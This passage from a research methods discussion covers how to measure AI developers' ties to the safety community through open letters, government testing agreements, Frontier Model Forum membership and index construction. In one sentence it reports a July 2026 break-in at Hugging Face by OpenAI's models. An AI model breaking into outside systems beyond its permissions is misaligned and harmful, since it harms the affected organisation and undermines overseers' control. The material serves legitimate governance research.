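The people who signed "Pacing the Frontier" asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they were not yet asking any company to slow down. They were particularly concerned about AI that designs its own successors faster than people can understand or control. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they "don't want a pause" but do want the option of one.

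The copy that akrolsmir saved on 28 July has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Most of the other 18 worked at smaller AI companies. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had one each, and xAI and the three Chinese developers had none. Nolan reported more than 1,200 signatories the next day, so a study should give the date of the copy it uses.

The order of the top three has reversed since 2023, with Anthropic going from the fewest signatories of the three to the most. Part of the change must come from its growth, and comparing the share of employees who signed would require each company's headcount in July 2026. Leadership may also matter, because signing is less risky for employees when their boss has signed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed, while neither Altman nor Hassabis is among the names in the launch-day copy.

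Meta changed even more. None of its leaders signed in 2023, but its chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed this letter and commented that AI is progressing at a rate society might not be ready for. A coder who relied only on the 2023 list would miss this shift. However, at least four of Meta's signatories had job titles that mention preparedness, frontier-risk evaluations or safety evaluations. Some of Meta's 62 signatures may therefore result from its testing, and those signatures can't help explain that testing.

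Almost a quarter of the signatories, 267 people, signed anonymously. That option probably brought in people who feared their employers' reaction, so a missing signature is somewhat more informative than it was in 2023. But nobody outside the organizing group can check the anonymous signatories' jobs or compare their names with other lists. Mistral's only signatory is anonymous, so its count returns to zero if only named people are included.

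Seventy signatories left public comments, which show how much people who sign the same text can disagree. Schulman wrote of a "possible need for coordination mechanisms". Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, thought that people might soon want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A researcher studying shared belief would learn more from coding these comments than from counting signatures, although commenters probably hold stronger views than people who only sign.

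### Using more than one letter

The three texts set different thresholds for signing:

| Text | What a signatory endorses | What she can still reject |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statement | Extinction risk from AI deserves global priority | Any particular policy |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | A prohibition until there is scientific consensus on safety and public support | Limits on less capable AI |
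| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | US support for tools that could slow development | Slowing down now |

Because of these differences, a fall in signatures from one letter to the next doesn't show that a firm has moved away from the community. Anthropic had 15 signatories on the 2023 statement but 6 on the superintelligence statement, even though the company grew rapidly in between. The most likely reason is that the second statement called for a prohibition, which was harder to endorse.

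The study also requires a tie to exist by 31 December 2024, so only the 2023 statement can count toward the main measure. A researcher who studies models released after mid-2026 could move the cutoff and include the superintelligence statement. Including "Pacing the Frontier" would require more care, because many people seem to have signed it out of alarm over the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, so their signatures partly reflect a reaction to that one event.

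Adding the letters together would count some people several times. Victoria Krakovna and Rif Saurous of Google and Leo Gao of OpenAI signed both the 2023 statement and "Pacing the Frontier". All three are also in *Individual Signatories*, the list for a separate call for international "red lines" on AI. A firm where a few people signed several letters could outscore one where more people signed only one. A study that uses several letters should count each person once and report which letters each firm's total comes from.

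## Coding testing agreements and Frontier Model Forum membership

A testing agreement or membership of the Frontier Model Forum commits a whole firm, whereas a signature on a letter commits only one person. Both are fairly easy to look up, since most come with an announcement and a date. But both are close to the practice the study wants to explain, because safety institutes sign agreements so that they can test models, and the Forum expects its members to test their own.

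### What the US agreements allow

The US AI Safety Institute announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, on 29 August 2024. The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each firm's memorandum gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute and the firms would also work together on research into evaluating capabilities and risks and reducing those risks.

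Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. By then the institute had become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and had renegotiated the two earlier agreements. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements allow evaluation before and after release, and testing in classified settings. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards, because evaluators learn little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it refuses to discuss them. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by that date, but the announcement doesn't break them down by developer, so a coder can't credit any developer with a share.

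The announcement also mentions "previously announced partnerships" without naming the partners. A spokesperson quoted in Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) identified them as Anthropic and OpenAI, so the coder should date Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's agreements to May 2026. Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI* instead took the earlier partners to be the same three firms as in the new agreements, which would mean that Google and Microsoft had signed before then.

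xAI did have an earlier agreement, but nobody had announced it. It became public only in March 2025, when Ben Buchanan, who had advised the Biden administration on AI, mentioned it on a podcast. Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny* (2025) then confirmed that the two sides had signed under Biden. His term ended on 20 January 2025, so the agreement probably meets the study's cutoff of 31 December 2024, but the report doesn't prove it. A coder who had collected only official announcements in early 2025 would have given xAI a zero that was wrong.

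Meta's position is uncertain for a different reason. On 24 June 2026, Engadget's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* relayed a New York Times report that Meta was the only major developer that had not volunteered its models for review. Meta's spokesperson hoped to sign an agreement soon. The coder should enter "no agreement" for Meta up to that date and "unknown" afterwards, unless she finds a dated announcement. Seven weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* had claimed that every major US lab took part. Neither outlet counted Amazon as a major developer, so these reports are not evidence of Amazon's position.

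The public record got worse during 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported that in May the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website on the three new agreements. The coder should therefore save a copy of every page she uses. In June, an executive order set up a separate voluntary scheme in which firms give the government up to 30 days with a model before release. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini 2026) reported that only participating companies would see the scheme's details. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic were among those at a briefing on the draft in August, but attendance does not count as an agreement. From then on, a developer with no announced agreement might still be taking part in secret.

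### A safety institute that changed its purpose

A study that counts these agreements as ties must also decide whether the US agency belongs to the AI safety community. The main rule classifies an organization by its stated main work. In 2024 the agency's stated purpose was to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems, so it arguably qualified.

CAISI is a weaker candidate. When the Trump administration renamed the institute in June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained of regulation in the name of national security and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards" (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). According to SSTI, an organization that follows innovation policy, CAISI's new priorities were to serve as industry's main point of contact for testing and to help firms develop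 voluntary standards.

By November 2026 the agency was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of the same name, the agency is to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattack and biological and chemical weapons, assess adversaries' systems, and guard American technology against burdensome foreign regulation. The page's examples of risks do not include scheming or misalignment, so an agreement with the agency should predict a firm's cyber and biological tests better than its tests for misalignment.

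The center's day-to-day work changed less than its official purpose. Tom's Hardware judged that its core function had stayed largely the same, and Axios noted that it had kept testing models even though observers expected it to promote faster development. Its staff still have links to the AI safety community. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once advised Open Philanthropy and later founded the Alignment Research Center. A developer's engineers may therefore still meet community members there.

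The study's cutoff date avoids most of this problem, since only agreements with the original institute can count toward the main measure. With a later cutoff, the researcher should record agreements with each version of the agency separately. Otherwise, Microsoft's 2026 agreement with a national security body would count the same as Anthropic's 2024 agreement with a safety body.

### The UK AI Security Institute

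The UK institute had "Safety" in its name until February 2025 and still fits the main rule better than CAISI does. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The documents published by OpenAI with GPT-5.6 and by Anthropic with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found, but none that CAISI found. A firm may therefore learn more from working with the UK institute than with CAISI.

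Formal UK agreements are harder to find than evidence of the tests. Microsoft announced an agreement on testing and evaluation with the UK institute in May 2026, alongside its American one. According to Axios, Anthropic said the testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet before its release in early 2025 was part of its partnerships with both institutes. The UK government has also signed broader memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI, but these are mainly about economic growth and public services. The coder should both search for signed agreements and read the documents that came with each flagship model, and record which institute each entry refers to.

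### Grading the contact

A yes-or-no code would treat a vague promise to cooperate and a completed test as the same thing. A graded code separates them:

- 0, no contact: no dated source shows any agreement or cooperation.
- 1, general memorandum: the firm agreed to cooperate or share information, but not to provide models for testing.
- 2, testing agreement: the text, or an official summary, provides for access to the firm's models.
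- 3, testing before release: a dated source shows that the institute tested a named model before the public could use it, with access from the developer.
- 4, published result: the institute or the developer published what such a test found.

Grade 1 also covers membership of the consortium that the US institute launched in February 2024. More than 200 organizations joined, including Amazon and Meta, so membership shows only limited contact.

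Anthropic and xAI are useful test cases because their public records are so different.

| Developer | On 31 December 2024 | In late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 4: the US and UK institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and published results in November 2024 | 4: the document for Mythos and Fable lists vulnerabilities that the UK institute found |
| xAI | Probably 2: an unannounced memorandum, signed by 20 January 2025 | 2: a testing agreement announced in May 2026 |

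xAI's first entry depends on two assumptions. The coder has to assume that the parties signed before the end of December, and that the memorandum provided for testing as Anthropic's and OpenAI's did. If it was only a promise to cooperate, xAI gets a 1. For the later date, Engadget mentions reports that xAI and others had been sharing models with the government for months. That doesn't identify a model or a test, so it isn't enough for a 3.

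The top grade depends partly on whether the agency is allowed to publish. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told CAISI in June 2026 to pause its public reports on model reviews. A firm whose model CAISI tested that summer might therefore get no higher than a 3, however closely it cooperated. The coder should record "publication paused" beside such an entry and check whether the developer published the findings itself.

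### Tests that need no agreement

CAISI has also tested models from firms with which it has no known agreement. NIST's news list includes CAISI's evaluation of several DeepSeek models, and the agency's current page lists an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI could test it without contacting the company.

Grades 3 and 4 require access from the developer. Without this requirement, DeepSeek would get a 4 for having a published result, two grades above xAI. An American agency's suspicion of a Chinese firm would then count as evidence that the firm is close to the safety community. The agency's tests don't belong with the evidence on safety practice either, because DeepSeek didn't run or request them.

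The rule matters for American firms too. If Meta releases a model with open weights, any institute can test it without Meta's help, so a test alone is not evidence of Meta's ties. The coder needs a source showing that Meta provided early access, specialist support or a version with fewer safeguards.

### Who belongs to the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The Forum's news list shows no other new members up to February 2026, so the known total is six. In late 2026 the Forum released a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques that get round a model's safeguards. Its announcement, *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, includes statements from all of these firms except Meta. Meta may not have sent one, so the missing statement is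 not evidence that it left, but it is a good reason to check the Forum's member page on the day of coding and to record an end date for any firm that has gone.

Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* summarises the four conditions the founders set for new members. A firm had to develop and deploy frontier models, be dedicated to their safety, take part in joint projects, and share research and information. The Forum's membership rules require a firm to demonstrate this dedication, including by showing its processes for assessing the safety of its models.

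Members pay for the Forum, so it depends on the developers and doesn't make them dependent on a safety funder. Its AI Safety Fund, which has given research grants since 2024, is a partial exception to the Forum's separation from the AI safety community. The fund started with money from the four founding firms and from donors including Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic. That connects the Forum to an EA-linked funder, but Tallinn's donation went to researchers and didn't make any member dependent on him.

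It is also unclear how much members learned from the Forum that outsiders couldn't. The Forum published its early best practices for safety evaluations in July 2024 and a classification of tests to run before release that December. Non-members such as Mistral and xAI could read both for free. In March 2025, members agreed to share information on threats and vulnerabilities with each other, but this came after the study's cutoff, so it can't be part of the tie that the study measures.

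### How much of the outcome each indicator contains

Whether a testing agreement has outcome overlap depends on its grade and on how the study defines testing.

A general memorandum passes, because a firm can sign one and never test anything. Grade 2 is doubtful. In principle, a developer with no tests of its own could agree to let CAISI run some, so the agreement does not require the firm to do any testing of its own. But it commits the firm to having its models tested for dangerous capabilities, which is very close to the outcome. At grades 3 and 4 the test has already happened, so these grades record the outcome itself if the study counts tests by outsiders as part of a developer's safety practice.

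The government testing of Claude 3.7 Sonnet can be counted twice. One coder gives Anthropic a 3 for its ties because of this testing, and another uses it to credit Anthropic with testing before release. The study then reports that ties and testing are correlated, even though both scores record the same test. If the second coder counts only tests that Anthropic's own staff ran, the scores no longer record the same test, although the two kinds of test may still share methods and people.

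Forum membership overlaps with safety assessments because of the Forum's entry rules, which Amazon and Meta had to satisfy. The founders faced no such check, but they wrote rules that suited firms like their own, and OpenAI and Anthropic had already worked with ARC Evals on testing. All six members should therefore have safety assessments, even if membership never changed any firm's behavior.

For this reason, neither indicator should be in the main measure of ties. Both are still worth collecting because they describe real contact and other researchers use them.

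### Whether early membership can still predict later testing

One argument for keeping Forum membership in the measure is that Meta joined in May 2024, before it published its tests of Muse Spark in 2026, so membership could have led to the tests. Having a process for assessing models in 2024 also doesn't guarantee published tests two years later. A member could stop testing, or test for cyberattack but never for misalignment. If members still tested more in 2026, membership helped predict testing that the entry rules did not guarantee. The same argument applies to Anthropic's and OpenAI's agreements of August 2024.

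This is a good argument for using membership to forecast which developers will publish tests next year, as an insurer might want to do. It is a much weaker argument that membership measures influence, because firms tend to keep doing what they already do. Suppose six firms test in 2024, five don't, and none of them ever changes. If a club admits only the six and then does nothing, membership in 2024 perfectly predicts testing in 2026, even though the club had no effect.

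To tell whether membership improves testing or developers that already test well are more likely to join, a researcher could compare members with non-members that tested equally well when the members joined. If the members then improved more, the Forum might be responsible. But only five of the eleven developers are outside the Forum, and a study probably wouldn't find one whose testing in May 2024 matched Amazon's or Meta's.

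Following one firm over time is more practical. Meta's April 2024 model card for Llama 3 described work with outside experts on whether the model would help people with chemical, biological and other weapons. Meta joined the Forum a month later, so the Forum cannot have started this testing. By 2026 Meta was also publishing tests on AI research and development and on misalignment. The Forum might have contributed to that expansion, and the researcher could look for evidence in the citations and acknowledgements of Meta's testers. But new laws and competition from other developers could explain the expansion equally well.

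### Developers that could not have signed or joined

Under US testing agreements, the coder should enter "not eligible" for DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai, which are the clearest such cases. CAISI's mandate includes treating Chinese systems as an adversary's and searching them for back doors and foreign influence, so a voluntary agreement to share unreleased models was never realistic for these firms.

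Whether Chinese firms are eligible for the Forum is less certain, since none of the four membership conditions set in 2023 mentions nationality. But all its known members are American, and they share information on security weaknesses. They seem unlikely to share it with a Chinese rival while the US government warns of back doors in Chinese models. The coder can reasonably enter "probably not eligible", with a note that this is her own judgement. If she finds that the Forum refused a Chinese applicant, she can remove the "probably".

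Mistral could have had some of these ties, but it is French, and CAISI's known agreements are all with American firms or their subsidiaries, such as the London-based Google DeepMind. The UK institute had fewer reasons to avoid Mistral, so a zero for UK contact is somewhat informative. France set up its own AI evaluation institute, INESIA, in early 2025, after the study's cutoff. A later study that checked only American and British agreements would be unfair to Mistral.

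The Forum also excludes firms without a frontier model, which the founders defined, according to Campus Technology, as one that will exceed existing capabilities. Read literally, this would exclude any developer a year behind the leaders, however keen it is on safety. Amazon's admission suggests that the founders didn't apply the definition so strictly. For Mistral, the coder should check how its best model compared with those of Amazon and Meta in 2024 before treating its absence as a choice.

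Eligibility also changes over time. The Commerce Department created the US institute only in November 2023, so no developer could have an agreement with it before then. The institute also had to choose which firms to approach first. Microsoft had no agreement when Anthropic and OpenAI signed theirs in August 2024, but that might have reflected the institute's priorities more than Microsoft's. Emails or interviews about who contacted whom would help settle this, because a list of signatures doesn't include that information.

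### The White House accord as a check on both indicators

A large American firm may sign agreements with government testers because it is large and American, whatever its ties to the safety community. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the heads of several technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, provides a rough check for this. It came too late to explain any testing in the study, and nothing suggests that the White House chose the signatories for their ties to the community. If an indicator identifies the same developers as the accord, it may be measuring their size or their relations with the government.

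The accord calls for each company to have internal controls on cyber, biological and chemical risks, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor, and oversight by a board committee. These provisions overlap with the outcome even more than the two indicators do, so the accord should never be used as a measure of ties.

News reports disagree about who signed. NDTV Profit named Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. RedState's *Trump Officially Inaugurates New Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), an opinion piece on a partisan site, adds Jeff Bezos for Amazon and Satya Nadella for Microsoft. The shorter list is better supported, but a copy of the signed page would settle the matter. The table omits Nvidia because it is not one of the eleven developers.

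| Developer | US testing agreement by May 2026 | Forum member | Accord, shorter list | Accord, longer list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Meta | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | None announced | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | None announced | No | No | No |

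On the shorter list, testing agreements match the accord for nine of the eleven developers and Forum membership matches for eight. On the longer list, agreements again match for nine and membership matches for ten. These totals are less informative than they look because four of the matches in each come from the French and Chinese firms, which nobody would expect to sign an accord with the American president. Among the seven American developers, agreements match for five on either list, while membership matches for four on the shorter list and six on the longer one.

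Because all seven American firms signed, checking against the longer list would do almost nothing to separate them. An indicator that closely matched the list would mainly distinguish American developers from foreign ones. Finding such a match would still be useful, because a study might otherwise report that ties to the safety community explain a difference that nationality explains just as well.

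A close match does not prove that an indicator measures the wrong thing. The five developers with testing agreements by May 2026 are the same five with at least one leader who signed the 2023 extinction statement. Leaders' signatures therefore match the accord as closely as the agreements do, but it is unlikely that leaders signed in 2023 because of their relations with the Trump administration.

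How each agreement came about is more informative than the number of matches. The government repeatedly emailed Meta to ask for its models, so whether a firm has an agreement depends partly on which firms officials want to test. In June 2026 the government put Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 under export controls, which effectively took them off the market for a time. After that, any developer with a powerful model had a commercial reason to cooperate with government testers, whether or not it knew anyone in the safety community.

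Anthropic's case also shows that a developer doesn't need friendly relations with the government to have a testing agreement. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, after a dispute over guardrails on autonomous weapons. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days into his job as CAISI's director, reportedly because of his ties to the company. Anthropic still had renegotiated its agreement by May and signed the accord in September. Having one of the most capable models seems to explain this better than being on good terms with officials.

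Future agreements will be harder to interpret. In November 2026, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the agency's independence. If the White House influences which firms the agency works with, a new agreement will reflect a developer's standing in Washington more than one from August 2024 does.

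## Combining indicators and setting a cut-off

Testing agreements and Forum membership overlap too much with testing to belong in the main measure of ties. The remaining indicators are staff origins, funding and signatures. A researcher can report these separately or combine them into an index, a rule that uses the indicators to assign each developer a single score or group.

Statisticians who compare countries have argued for years about whether to combine indicators into a single number. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), by the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes two camps without taking a side. One believes that a single number can capture something real and attract attention that a long table would not. The other would stop at a good set of indicators because it considers any weighting of them arbitrary. A researcher measuring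 a developer's ties to the safety community should first work out what a combined number would mean.

### Two models of an index

In a reflective index, the indicators are effects of one underlying thing. An anxiety questionnaire may include questions about poor sleep, worry and a racing heart because anxiety can cause all three. Anxious people tend to score higher on every question, so the answers correlate, and removing one question does little harm to the measure.

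In a formative index, the indicators together make up the thing being measured. *Index Construction with Formative Indicators* (Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer, 2001) uses the standard example of socioeconomic status, which is made up of education, income, occupation and residence. The indicators need not rise and fall together, since a pay rise improves someone's status without changing her education.

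In symbols, with η for closeness to the community and x for an indicator's score:

- Reflective: xᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ
- Formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + γₙxₙ + ζ

Here λ is how strongly closeness affects an indicator, and ε is the error in that indicator. In the formative equation, γ is how much an indicator contributes to closeness, and ζ is whatever contributes to closeness but is missing from the list.

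Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer would choose between the models by asking whether the concept causes the indicators or the reverse. If a developer hires twenty former METR employees, its exposure to the community rises at once, even if no EA-linked funder ever invests in it. The hires create the tie, so the formative model fits exposure better. It fits dependence on money for the same reason.

The reflective model fits better when the concept is shared belief. A founder who fears extinction from AI may sign a statement, hire safety researchers and look for sympathetic investors, all because of that fear. But the study has to check whether such beliefs, rather than ties, explain testing, so signatures should stay out of the main index. Including them would prevent the researcher from comparing firms that have similar beliefs but different ties.

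Under the formative model she also can't drop an indicator just because it is inconvenient. Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer quote Bollen and Lennox's warning that "omitting an indicator is omitting a part of the construct". If she leaves out funding, the index no longer covers dependence, so she should call it an index of exposure.

### Why Cronbach's alpha misleads

Cronbach's alpha is the usual statistic for checking whether indicators belong together. For Q indicators, the formula is:

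α = Q / (Q − 1) × (1 − sum of the indicators' variances / variance of their total)

Alpha is 0 when the indicators are unrelated and 1 when they correlate perfectly. According to the OECD, a common minimum is 0.7, though some researchers accept 0.6 and others want 0.8.

A low Cronbach's alpha is a sensible reason to abandon a questionnaire on anxiety, but not necessarily an index of ties. If three indicators of ties have equal variances and an average correlation of 0.1, alpha is 0.25, and the usual advice is to abandon the index. But the low value may only mean that the firms that hire from the community are not the ones that take its funding, which is no reason to ignore either kind of tie.

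A high alpha can be just as misleading. If a researcher counts signatures on three public letters as three separate indicators, alpha will probably be high because many of the same people sign all of them. But the index would mostly measure willingness to sign letters.

Researchers often remove whichever indicator lowers alpha most. The OECD tries this on the Technology Achievement Index, a United Nations index with eight indicators, using data for 23 countries. Removing exports of medium- and high-technology goods raises alpha from 0.70 to 0.77. But technology exports may be part of what "technology achievement" means, even if they correlate poorly with years of schooling. The same procedure could remove funding from an index of ties even though no one had decided that funding was irrelevant.

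Eleven developers are also too few to estimate correlations well. If they were a random sample and two indicators had a correlation of 0.5, the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.14 to 0.85. The OECD advises against this kind of analysis when there are few cases relative to the number of indicators.

Diamantopoulos and Winklhofer checked a formative index against outside evidence. They surveyed exporters about the resources each firm devoted to forecasting foreign sales, and analysed 173 complete questionnaires. They kept an indicator only if it correlated with a general statement about how few resources the firm devoted to forecasting, and nine of ten did. After further statistical tests reduced the nine to four, they checked that the four still covered the whole concept.

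A study of ties could ask several people who know the industry to rate each developer's contact with the safety community before they see any scores. If staff counts are unrelated to the ratings, there is probably a problem with one or the other. The ratings can't show which, because the raters may be relying on a firm's reputation.

### Putting indicators on one scale

A coder has to convert indicators with different units, such as twelve people and 3% of a firm's capital, to a common scale before adding them. The scale usually runs from 0 to 1, and the conversion method affects how far apart the developers appear. The table shows staff counts for five hypothetical developers converted in three ways.

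| People from alignment organizations | Min-max | Rank | Fixed standard of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range. This preserves relative distances, but every score depends on the largest firm. If that firm went from 40 people to 80, the scores of the three firms in the middle would halve even if none had lost anyone. Ranks avoid this problem, but they make the difference between 10 and 12 people look as large as the difference between 12 and 40.

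A fixed standard is better for measuring ties, because one developer's score then doesn't depend on another's hiring. In the last column, each person adds 0.05 up to a maximum of 1, which a developer reaches at twenty people. Beyond that, another hire probably adds little know-how that the developer lacks. The choice of twenty is a judgement, but the researcher can make it before coding the data.

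Averaging graded indicators requires the extra assumption that the steps between grades are equal. The grades for testing agreements, for example, run from 0 for no contact to 4 for a published result. They put the kinds of contact in order, but the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 3 to 4. If the researcher can't defend the assumption, she can reduce the scale to yes or no at a stated grade.

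### Choosing weights

The OECD calls weights "essentially value judgements", whichever technique produces them. Equal weights are also a judgement. For example, if an index has three measures of staffing (the number of former alignment staff, their share of technical staff and their share of senior posts) and one of funding, equal weights give staffing three quarters of the total weight.

Weights in an average also set an exchange rate between indicators. Suppose the staff scale reaches 1 at twenty people and the funding scale reaches 1 when EA-linked funders have supplied 10% of a developer's capital. With equal weights, one former METR employee then counts as much as half a percentage point of capital from those funders. A researcher should write this exchange rate down and, if it seems absurd, change the weights or stop averaging.

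Experts can help set weights, for instance by dividing 100 points among the indicators or comparing them two at a time. In the OECD's example, South Korea ranks fifth in technology with equal weights but second with weights from paired comparisons, which gave almost half the total weight to technology exports and university enrolment. Experts on AI safety would also bring their own views of which ties matter, and many of them belong to the community under study.

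Statistical methods such as factor analysis derive weights from the correlations between indicators. These weights correct for overlapping information but don't measure importance, so a researcher can't use them to decide whether money matters more than staff. With eleven developers, the correlations are also too uncertain to use.

Two hypothetical developers show how much can depend on the weights. Suppose the outcome is how firms lobby on AI laws, so testing agreements no longer overlap with it and can go into the index. Developer A is strong on people and money, and B is strong on agreements:

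| | People | Money | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Developer B | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

One researcher gives people, money and agreements a third of the weight each, so developer A scores 0.53 and developer B scores 0.43. Another considers people and money private ties and agreements formal ones, and gives each type half the weight, which leaves people and money with a quarter each. A's score falls to 0.45 and B's rises to 0.58.

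Both researchers can correctly say that they used equal weights, but with a cut-off of 0.5, B counts as weakly tied in one study and A does in the other. If people and money have equal weights, B scores higher than A once agreements have more than about 41% of the total weight. Reporting that figure is more useful than defending one set of weights, because readers can decide whether agreements should have more or less weight than that.

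### Means, "any tie" and "all ties"

The usual additive mean lets a high score on one indicator make up for a low score on another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes a root, reduces this effect. The OECD compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 with one that scores 6 on all four indicators. Both have an additive mean of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6.

A researcher can also skip averaging and set a minimum for each indicator. Under an "any tie" rule, a developer is weakly tied only if it falls below the minimum on every indicator. Under an "all ties" rule, falling below on one is enough. For A and B, with a cut-off of 0.5 throughout, the results are:

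| Rule | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Additive mean, a third each | 0.53 | 0.43, weakly tied |
| Additive mean, half for agreements | 0.45, weakly tied | 0.58 |
| Geometric mean, a third each | 0.46, weakly tied | 0.27, weakly tied |
| Geometric mean, half for agreements | 0.37, weakly tied | 0.38, weakly tied |
| Any tie | Not weakly tied | Not weakly tied |
| All ties | Weakly tied | Weakly tied |

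The geometric mean is a poor choice for measuring ties because a single zero makes the whole score zero, and zeros are common. Adding a small number to every score avoids this, but the result then depends on which number is added. A developer that scores 1, 1 and 0 on three indicators gets about 0.22 if the researcher adds 0.01 and about 0.49 if she adds 0.1.

An "all ties" rule is also open to the objection that staff and money are alternative ways for the community to influence a firm. A developer with many former METR employees can learn from them without receiving a grant. Requiring both ties would make sense only if influence needs both, for example if staff propose the tests and a funder has to press the firm to pay for them.

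The "any tie" rule fits this study best. The weak group is meant to show what developers do without much contact with the community, so a developer with even one substantial tie of any kind doesn't belong in it. An average can hide such a tie among several low scores.

Under this rule, one coding error can wrongly take a developer out of the weak group. Suppose each indicator has a 10% chance of wrongly showing a tie, independently of the others. With two indicators, a developer with no ties would have a 19% chance of leaving the weak group. With five, the chance would be 41%. The researcher should therefore use few indicators and set each indicator's minimum well above a stray hire or signature.

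### Where to put the cut-off

An average still needs a cut-off, and so does each indicator under the "any tie" rule. Suppose eleven developers score 0.82, 0.74, 0.69, 0.52, 0.47, 0.44, 0.31, 0.12, 0.08, 0.05 and 0.

A fixed cut-off of 0.5 puts seven of the developers in the weak group. A cut-off at the median, 0.44, puts five in that group but needs another rule to place the middle developer. A cut-off in the widest gap between scores, from 0.12 to 0.31, puts only four in the weak group.

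With so few developers, a cut-off at the widest gap is fragile, even though it seems to come from the data. If the coder corrects the score of 0.31 to 0.28, the widest gap becomes the one between 0.69 and 0.52, and the weak group grows from four developers to eight. A gap is convincing only if it is much wider than both the other gaps and the likely coding errors.

Splitting developers at the median guarantees two groups of similar size, which is convenient for statistics, but it can't show that a whole industry is close to the community or far from it. If every developer doubled its ties, about half would still count as weakly tied. Adding a twelfth firm to the study could also move one of the others across the cut-off.

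A fixed standard is the better main rule because a researcher can explain what it means. On the staff scale above, a cut-off of 0.5 means ten people from alignment organizations, and she can argue about whether ten people could plausibly change how a firm tests its models. She has to set the cut-off before seeing the scores and accept that one group may end up very small or empty.

Any cut-off loses information. The OECD criticizes methods that count countries as above or below average on these grounds, because a country far above the mean gets the same mark as one just over the threshold. In the list of eleven, a cut-off of 0.5 separates two developers with nearly identical scores, 0.52 and 0.47, and groups the second with a firm that scores 0.

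Keeping the continuous score avoids this. The researcher can plot ties against testing and look for a trend, though with only eleven points, one extreme firm can create or hide it. She also assumes that a step from 0 to 0.1 matters as much as one from 0.7 to 0.8, which is doubtful if the first few hires bring most of the know-how. As a compromise, she can mark a band around the cut-off, say from 0.4 to 0.6, and report the comparison with and without the developers inside it. Here the band contains three of the eleven developers, so leaving them out permanently would discard more than a quarter of the sample.

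### Unknown values and ineligible developers

A blank cell can mean a real zero, "unknown" or "not eligible". Spreadsheets often treat all three as zero when adding up a total, so each needs its own code.

Deleting every developer with an unknown value is the simplest solution, but it would work badly here. The OECD cites a rule of thumb against deleting cases when more than 5% of an indicator's values are missing, and one unknown among eleven developers is 9%. The unknowns are also unlikely to be random, because the firms whose staff are hardest to trace are mostly Chinese. Deleting them would remove much of the likely comparison group.

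Statisticians often fill gaps with estimates, a practice called imputation. The crudest method uses the average of the known values. For staff origins, that would give a firm whose employees have no LinkedIn profiles a score based partly on Anthropic's and OpenAI's hiring, and move it toward the middle only because its data are missing. More sophisticated methods predict the missing value from the other indicators, but they need more than eleven cases and usually assume that the gaps don't depend on the missing values. The OECD notes that no statistical test can confirm that assumption.

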